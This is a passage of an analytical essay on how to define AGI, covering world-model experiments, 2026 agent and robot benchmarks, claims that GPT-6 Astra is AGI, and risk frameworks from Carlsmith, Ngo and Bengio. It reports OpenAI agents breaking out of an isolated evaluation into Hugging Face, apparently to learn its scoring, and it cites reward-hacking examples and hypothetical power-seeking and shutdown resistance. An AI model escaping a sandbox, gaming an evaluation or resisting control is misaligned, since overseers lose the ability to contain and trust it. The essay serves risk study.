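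The second network was also larger and had about 40 times as much training data, but the variety of the data probably mattered more than the quantity. A third network, just as large as the second, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes and handled detours no better than the first. The pattern was the same in Othello. Vafa and colleagues retested the original networks, and the one trained on random games did well on their stricter tests and played nearly perfect games after forced moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed almost at once after forced moves. Experts rarely reach strange positions, so their games contain few examples of how to get out of one.

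In tiny worlds, training on varied records of actions can be enough for planning. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained networks on sequences of random actions from five standard planning problems, without showing them the states. They then extracted rules from the networks for what each action requires and changes, and an ordinary planning program could use these rules to reach new goals from new starting points. The training sequences included impossible actions labelled as impossible, information seldom found in ordinary writing.

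### Predicting an orbit without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton was the first to explain its motion by a force that also acts on falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

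They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should follow Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit those predictions found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

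One could object that the network didn't need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another and barely moved their sun, so a planet's mass hardly affected its path, and Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict it. The researchers partly answered this objection by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass. They still got the wrong law, in which force fell off exponentially with distance.

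The data may not be the main obstacle. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also treats the cause of the failure as an open question, and looks for it in a network's *inductive biases*, the assumptions that favour some explanations of the data over others.

The 2025 study also returned to Othello. After further training to output the whole board, a network often got some of the discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, since predicting where a planet will be next week doesn't require knowing the forces on it, though predicting what would happen if the sun lost half its mass does.

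### Predicting what a command will do

Two more recent studies used real language models and tested directly whether they could predict the effects of actions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the history of an agent's work in a text environment, along with the agent's next action, and asked it to predict the environment's exact response. They tested existing chatbots, then trained two base models further on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

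| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| School science experiments | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Text adventure | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Online software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The scores for the text adventure are probably too low, because a correct prediction in different words counted as wrong. For household tasks and science experiments, the trained model received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to work out what was in a closed drawer.

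Small errors can add up over a long task, so Li and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks inside the Qwen model's simulation and then replayed their actions in the real environment. For household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment, and the simulation remained reliable when the rooms had new layouts. In the online shop, the replayed actions succeeded only 67% as often, largely because the model couldn't predict what a search would return. When one agent started from real search results, its ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

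Here too, a simulator of the science experiments worked better for a weaker agent when it had learned from a wider range of recorded behaviour. When the simulator had learned only from GPT-4o's attempts, the weaker agent's replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as its real ones. When it had learned from the same number of attempts by four different agents, the figure was 81%.

The predictions also helped agents choose. A purchase ended the shopping task, and the agent couldn't undo it. When agents could use the simulation up to twice to predict a purchase's outcome, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%.

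*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, June 2026) extended this approach to seven kinds of software environment: command lines, programming projects, web search, other online tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions, with screens described in text. For each of 2,170 test cases, another AI model compared the predicted response with the real one and graded the prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy.

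The larger version averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and four points above the same model without this training. These scores are grades, not percentages of correct predictions. No model scored above 38 on web search, where the response depends on facts that the model may not know and that keep changing. Factual accuracy was also the weakest of the five qualities.

The Qwen Team then ran the last stage of a model's training on command lines alone. Its grade on command lines rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its grades in three other environments rose by between 5 and 12 points. The researchers conclude that it had learned something general about how environments respond to actions. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. The model had no earlier training as a simulator, so it may have spent those steps learning what the task required.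 Better evidence is that agents that practised in the simulation improved on real search tasks. In one comparison they scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for agents that had practised with a live search engine.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Ability tested | Distance from the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Representing the present state | New games of the same kind | Good |
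| Taxi routes without detours | Choosing the next turn | New trips of the same kind | Good |
| Taxi routes with detours | Keeping track after an unplanned turn | Far for shortest routes, near for random ones | Bad for shortest routes, good for random ones |
| Planetary positions | Predicting the next state | New solar systems of the same kind | Good |
| Gravitational force | Applying what it learned to a new quantity | Far | Bad |
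| Text and software environments | Predicting the effect of an action | Mostly near | Good in orderly worlds, worse in open-ended ones |

Networks did well when the test resembled their training and badly when it required something their original task had never rewarded. This also explains why networks trained on random Othello games passed the 2024 test, which concerned legal continuations, but similar networks failed the 2025 test, which required them to learn new facts about the board from about 100 examples. A network can track the board well enough to continue a game without storing it in a form that makes every other question about it easy to answer.

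These studies don't settle the dispute about text. The Othello, taxi and orbit networks weren't trained on ordinary language, so their failures don't show what a model can learn from a large body of writing. The software studies used real language models, but software mostly communicates in text, so LeCun could accept all their results and still say that they don't carry over to a physical setting such as a kitchen.

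In a better experiment, researchers would train otherwise identical networks from scratch on three kinds of data: ordinary text, ordinary text with video, and ordinary text with written records of people and machines trying things out, including their failures. They would then build physical arrangements that nobody had described before, such as a pile of odd objects, and ask each network what would happen if someone pulled one out. Every network would get the same written description, so that the ones without video wouldn't fail just because they couldn't see the pile. The researchers would repeat the test with increasing amounts of training data and compare the answers with what happened.

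If the network with video kept the same lead however much text the others had, LeCun would be right that text lacks something essential. If ordinary text gradually closed the gap, the other networks would have had too little text. If only the records of trial and error closed it, the problem would have been what people choose to write down. The last outcome seems the most likely, given how much varied records helped with the taxi routes, Othello and the science experiments. Even then, some physical knowledge, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, may be impossible to put into writing, and only a test with a robot could measure it.

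## Acting in the real world, and how far current systems do it

The best-known robot test of general intelligence is making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever be able to do this, and in 2012 Goertzel and colleagues suggested it as a test for AGI. As MIRI describes it, the robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet. Goertzel's robot student test, also from 2012, requires a robot to earn a university degree in the same way as people do.

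Both tests need a body, but most of the agents that companies now sell work only through a computer. Whether those agents act in "the real world" depends on whether the phrase means working in a physical setting or having real consequences. By the second meaning, an agent that makes a bank transfer qualifies, even though the action is barely physical, and one that makes coffee in a simulated kitchen does not.

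### A kitchen or a bank account

The best argument for requiring a body is that nobody can prepare a stranger's kitchen in advance. Google could map the roads before its car drove on them, but it can't map the inside of every cupboard. Software is already divided into buttons, menus and labelled fields because people designed it to be easy to use, and an agent that books a hall through a website benefits from that work. In a kitchen, the agent would have to decide for itself what could serve as a coffee filter, and it would have to decide quickly if milk was already heating on the stove.

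The robot student test supports this argument less well. Many people earn degrees online, so a system without a body could do much of the same work. Compared with the coffee test, the student test mainly adds length, since a student has to build on the first year's mathematics in the second.

The opposing argument is that actions taken through a computer count as acting in the real world because they have consequences there. When an agent emails a venue and pays a deposit, the staff turn other customers away. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without bodies. A paralysed person who organises conferences by computer acts in the real world and has general intelligence, but would fail the coffee test. An agent with a budget could also hire someone to make the coffee.

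Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes close to this view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He recalls that in 2015 OpenAI's founders imagined an AI that could help with any task because it saw the pixels on a screen and used a keyboard and mouse. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connection for each program an AI used, and many programs didn't allow one. Brockman thinks a model that can use programs through the ordinary screen is close to a "universal connector".

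The argument from consequences is the better guide to what a definition should require, because the coffee test would deny general intelligence to some people. The argument for a body is still a useful warning that success in surroundings people have tidied up is weak evidence of success in untidy ones. Trouble much like that caused by hot milk can also arise outside a kitchen, as when a venue manager changes the price halfway through a negotiation or an offer expires at noon.

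### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, possibly to this model, and he stressed the model's ability to operate a computer. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

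Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had also said in March that year that AGI "has already been achieved". If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had changed his definition. In March he had defined it as an AI that could create a billion-dollar company. Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't mention this test in September, and quoted an analyst who thought Astra could pass it in theory but called it "a hypothetical" until somebody builds such a business.

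Huang was not a neutral observer, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (TNW, 2026). TNW, a technology site, contrasted his post with one by Jakub Pachocki, who runs the research that produced Astra and wanted AI development to slow down. TNW thought Brockman was relying on an OpenAI definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", while the AGI Society found no definition in either man's statement. That phrase wouldn't settle much anyway. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "smarter" seems clear but becomes unclear when someone tries to measure it.

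Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting a corporate takeover of a scientific question. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

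Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop the definition based on ten cognitive abilities, but then pointed to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. He and Miles Brundage had said that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's complaint is fair, since anyone who names a new standard after each advance should explain what was wrong with the old one. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he hadn't shown that Astra met the easier standard either.

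The AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. A more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra had then formalised and checked it.

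Johnson went further and concluded that nobody can judge whether Astra is an AGI while the term has no stable definition. That is true when no definition is specified, but several individual definitions are precise enough for us to check whether a given system meets them.

### The same model with two kinds of memory

The most discussed evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose goals and rules players have to discover for themselves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both of those earlier models scored below 0.5%.

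ARC Prize ran Astra with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
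| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run with the adapter was also cheaper than the best standard run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the top row, where Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beat Astra at maximum effort without it by 34 points. TNW also corrected a comparison it had printed itself. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in that setup and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

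TNW's headline overstates the adapter's role. The adapter uses features that any developer can switch on, and OpenAI describes them as general settings that don't target these games. The human players could also remember their earlier thinking, and few people would do well at an unfamiliar game if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notebook to go by. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made this case in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models, since Nvidia built a scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

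Both scores therefore depend on the setup as well as the model. The 62.7% partly reflects how well Astra decides what to write down, and it reaches 99.9% when it doesn't have to decide. The standard setup is better for comparing models, because it is the same for all of them. But the question of whether an AGI exists is about the best whole system that people can actually use, and that system had almost no room left to improve on this test. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too. That seems a reasonable hope, but it is a higher standard than the human players had to meet.

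Astra also needed few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

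In a third setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. Astra wrote down part of its model of the world and planned with it, whereas the theorem about general agents shows only that an outsider could extract such a model from a good agent's choices.

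ARC Prize nevertheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. Unlike a kitchen, they change only when the player acts.

### What agents do at a computer

OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on a computer, is closer to office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The scoring gives partial credit, so 72.6% isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. An agent that filled in a booking form correctly except for the date might still earn points. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, so the agent never had to deal with a venue that didn't reply.

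Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists with its computer-use tests, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks in either test, so the second score shouldn't be read as a share of professional work. The comparisons between models are more useful. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled the 18.1% scored by its predecessor, Sol, and the best rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%. On OSWorld, Astra led Claude Opus 5 by only 2.4 points, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

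Agents can also be measured by how long their tasks would take a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, largely on software tasks. This doesn't mean that a model can work for 27 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. A 50% success rate would also be too low for an organiser to keep the job.

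The figure of 27 hours is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions hardly changed the rate of improvement but did change the horizons themselves. People differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 software tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

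A bigger worry is that the horizon may not carry over to work that no program can check. METR included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because it is easiest to apply where a program can check answers immediately.

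Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap may arise because the extrapolations estimate horizons indirectly, from models' general benchmark scores, but the messiness of real projects is the most likely reason for most of it.

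Agents already do some paid work with little supervision. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says that about a month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, its engineers had to choose between reading the changes a model had made to the design and letting it find more improvements. They let it continue. When they later read the changes, they recognised several from their own to-do list that they would never have reached. Brockman is an executive describing his own product. By his account, this worked because the engineers had written the design so that software could verify it, so they knew the changes were correct before anyone understood them.

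Few jobs come with a checker like that. Anthropic's Fable 5 could fully automate 15.8% of freelance projects, which is a better guide to ordinary work. Fable 5 is older than Astra, though, and the jump on AutomationBench suggests that newer systems would do better. No AI system is known to have passed Huang's billion-dollar test, which suggests that running a business is even further off.

### A robot that charred the egg

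Some evidence since September counts against LeCun's view that language models have too little knowledge of the physical world. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. By November, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that sells evaluations. Playground tracks five sets of robot tasks. In August the best system could do a quarter of the tasks reliably, meaning at least four times in five, and by November it could do 43%. In the year before August, the figure had risen by only eight points.

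These models take images as input, and their developers have trained them extensively to complete tasks, so they aren't pure text predictors. But they are general-purpose models, and their success makes it harder to treat digital and physical ability as separate.

The fullest test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It put several models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

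OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Yet all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. The models' results did not track how much thought each task takes, since a child who can't yet add on an abacus can put a shirt in a washing machine.

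One task was to pour water from a kettle through a coffee filter without spilling more than 5% of it. This is a small part of the coffee test, made easier because the equipment was known in advance and some practice was allowed. In a fair comparison, people would control the same simulated body through the same interface, since its three-fingered hands may partly explain the difficulty with laundry.

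Models do worse at controlling real robots, though they are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The September version of Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and the November version 41.2%. The November version also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in this test before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

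*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the most revealing study for the coffee test, gave the September model a household to look after. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and, once the egg had set, correctly decided to turn off the burner. But the decision took 8 seconds, and the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. Astra also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap, which needed to be turned, until the sink overflowed. It dealt only with the current step and overlooked things that a person would expect without being told.

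The tap is just the kind of problem Wozniak had in mind, because the robot hasn't seen it before and has to work out how to use it. The egg is a different problem. Astra knew what to do, but it chose its actions as though nothing in the kitchen would change while it was deciding, as in an ARC game. Faster models could fix much of that without being any more intelligent in most senses of the word. An agent can make the same mistake outside a kitchen. If it takes an hour to compare two halls, for example, it may accept an offer that has already lapsed.

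### Which definitions current systems meet

| Definition or test | Do current systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | They take on new tasks described in language |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Yes, in a weak form | They pursue goals in games, software and robot bodies, but with uneven success |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | Yes | ChatGPT already met it in 2023 |
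| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Can't be judged | No agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Can't be judged | The definition's website listed no model newer than GPT-5 in August |
| Legg and Hutter | Can't be judged | A score with no threshold, which nobody can calculate exactly |
| ARC Prize | No | They can't yet learn every skill that people can |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Low success on whole freelance projects, and weak physical skills |
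| Coffee test | Not on current evidence | Unfamiliar fixtures and a world that doesn't wait |
| Robot student test | Can't be judged | Good exam results don't show that a robot could complete the course |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | No | Still hypothetical |

The second row matters most for the tradition that defines intelligence by goals. Astra uses the same model to discover the aim of a game that nobody has explained, work through forms on a screen and move a robot's arms. Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, the bundle of narrow programs, could not do this. Pennachin and Goertzel never specified how well a system has to perform, so a system with this range seems to qualify even if it makes mistakes. To exclude it, a definition would have to set a minimum level of reliability.

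ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Astra nearly perfected the foundation's games, but they test only part of that ability, and no model learned to load a washing machine in five practice attempts. Whether current systems meet the definition in OpenAI's charter is a closer call. If "most economically valuable work" covers only what people do at a computer, the rapid gains of 2026 could soon bring the definition within reach, and the 15.8% figure may already be out of date. Robots are still far from meeting it if the phrase also covers cleaning, building and nursing.

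Hendrycks and colleagues' test might be the easiest open case to settle, because it mostly requires someone to run it on a current model. The result would depend heavily on memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes across long coding sessions and search its earlier work, and Brockman told Stratechery that writing things down had gone "unreasonably far" as a substitute for learning. Hendrycks and colleagues might call that another contortion. But if an organiser's agent looks up a venue's odd booking rules in its notes every week and never gets them wrong, examiners would need a good reason to give it zero for memory storage.

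## Which definition serves the study of catastrophic risk

People who study catastrophic risk want to know which systems could kill a very large number of people or permanently take control away from humanity. A system's score for memory storage may decide whether it counts as AGI, but it has little bearing on how much harm the system could do. Scientific American points out that disagreement about what AGI is makes claims about its risks hard to interpret. Someone who calls AGI dangerous may mean a machine that passes every test, or one that resists when people try to switch it off.

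### Carlsmith's three conditions

Risk researchers often build goals into their terms because damage is much harder to stop when something is working to keep it going. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used this contrast to explain why losing control of capable agents would be worse than an ordinary accident. He focused on systems that meet three conditions:

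- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with covers power over people and the real world. It could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

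AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it fails the third condition. None of the conditions requires AGI, a term that Carlsmith says sometimes just means "you know, the big AI thing". A system that hacks and persuades better than anyone could meet all three conditions even if it could not load a dishwasher.

The conditions concern what a system does with its plans, not whether it has a body or an internet connection. A system that can only answer questions meets them if it chooses its answers to bring about some outcome, but a system that writes an excellent business plan only because the prompt called for one doesn't meet them.

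### From planning to power

Carlsmith's argument depends on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that a system will usually have a reason to seek power if it meets the three conditions and plans in pursuit of objectives its designers didn't intend. This is because power helps with almost any objective. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A when it should also supply town B. That is harmful, but engineers can fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to get better at supplying town A, or resisted when the engineers tried to take back the grid.

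OpenAI saw a simple version of this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, where it rewarded one team of AIs for hiding and the other for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although nobody had rewarded them for that. Carlsmith acknowledges that it isn't clear how much these AIs were planning.

One objection is that most people are intelligent planners but don't seem hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He takes more seriously the possibility that training might produce planners that never consider plans to gain power their designers didn't intend them to have. He suspects this would be hard to arrange, because such a system would have to keep passing over plans that it could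 tell would work.

The full argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Premise | For a pure text predictor |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people will be able to build and afford systems that meet all three conditions | Fails: it doesn't plan in pursuit of objectives |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | People may still want agents as well |
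| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | Fails: it has no objectives that could go wrong |
| 4. Some will seek power in ways that collectively cause over $1 trillion of damage | Fails: it isn't seeking anything |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Fails, because it depends on the fourth |
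| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | Unaffected, since it concerns the value of the outcome |

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which implies a roughly 8% chance that the other five premises are all true if the first is. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for the whole argument to over 10%.

A pure predictor isn't the kind of system the first premise describes, however much it knows about power. But the premise is about what people will be able to build, so one harmless predictor doesn't make it false. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planners. They are useful, they may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and they may appear by accident, since training a system hard enough on something like text prediction could produce internal planning that its designers didn't want. He gives most weight to usefulness,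 and says he would find it a substantial comfort if planners weren't uniquely useful. Companies have since spent heavily on turning language models into agents, which is strong evidence that they find agents useful.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR found that hundreds of them had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident shows that systems built from text predictors can pursue an outcome together, over many steps, in ways their developers didn't intend. We can learn little from it about prediction alone, because these agents had also been through post-training and worked through scaffolds. People could see that the agents were dangerous without deciding whether they were AGI.

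### Goals as a definition or as a prediction

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) defined AGI as AI whose general mental skills, including planning, let it match or beat people at many kinds of practical thinking, such as writing software or running a company. Their definition does not require the AI to have goals, by which they mean that it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They argued separately that such a system would probably acquire goals if developers trained it as they trained the models of the time, first on prediction and then with rewards based on human feedback.

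Two of the experiments that Ngo and colleagues cite show how this training can go wrong. In one, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping the ball. In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce during training but plentiful in the test, where the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Ngo and colleagues describe this key collecting as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Habit would explain it about as well, as it would for the language model that kept picking up a useless key in the grid experiment.

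By contrast, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, includes autonomy in the definition. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond the level of top experts, and that learns efficiently. Aguirre calls systems that work at an average human level "weak" AGI, and those that match experts at most tasks but have limited autonomy "partial" AGI. No human would qualify as a full AGI, since a full AGI would have the combined abilities of a large group of experts. "Autonomously" means without help or oversight, so a full AGI could still be working towards a goal that a person chose.

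For studying risk, Aguirre's top category sets the bar too high. A system that could outwit every security team in the world would not qualify if it wrote mediocre novels. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* similarly argues against waiting for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, because the events that matter will happen before then. It lists alternatives, including the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so.

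Including goals in the definition has a different drawback. If AGI pursues goals by definition, we learn nothing about the systems companies will build from the statement that AGI will pursue goals. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by treating goal pursuit as a prediction and arguing for it. Carlsmith avoids it too, because he makes goal pursuit a condition and then asks how likely people are to build something that meets it. Another advantage of his version is that it doesn't require a system to be good at everything.

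### Catastrophe without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build highly capable AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the range of actions open to the system. Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. A model trained only to match human text lacks goal-directedness, since it doesn't prefer one state of the world to another.

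They nevertheless warn that people could misuse an AI that has no goals, for example by asking it to design a biological weapon or write propaganda tailored to swing an election. The AI's lack of goals would not reduce the harm to victims, because the person using it would supply the goal.

Users could also turn it into an agent, deliberately or not, by running it in the same kind of loop that turns a text predictor into one. Carlsmith describes a version in which one system predicts a company's earnings, another writes plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings for the company, although none of its parts does so alone.

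So a definition that requires goals has to apply to the whole system, and even then it won't cover misuse. That omission may matter more than it once seemed to. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent AI from escaping human control by accident.

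### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes to prevent it with a system called Scientist AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* describes this approach as a bet that developers can turn growing capability into better explanations and predictions instead of open-ended agency. The system would help human scientists and check the actions that other AI agents propose.

An ordinary text predictor learns what people write, including their mistakes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a system to estimate what is true. Developers would first rewrite most of the training data as reports. "The catering will cost $8,000" would become "an organiser wrote that the catering will cost $8,000", and only things like direct measurements and proofs would remain as plain statements of fact. The system would then have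 to explain why the organiser wrote that, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. A user could ask about the cost itself and get a probability:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

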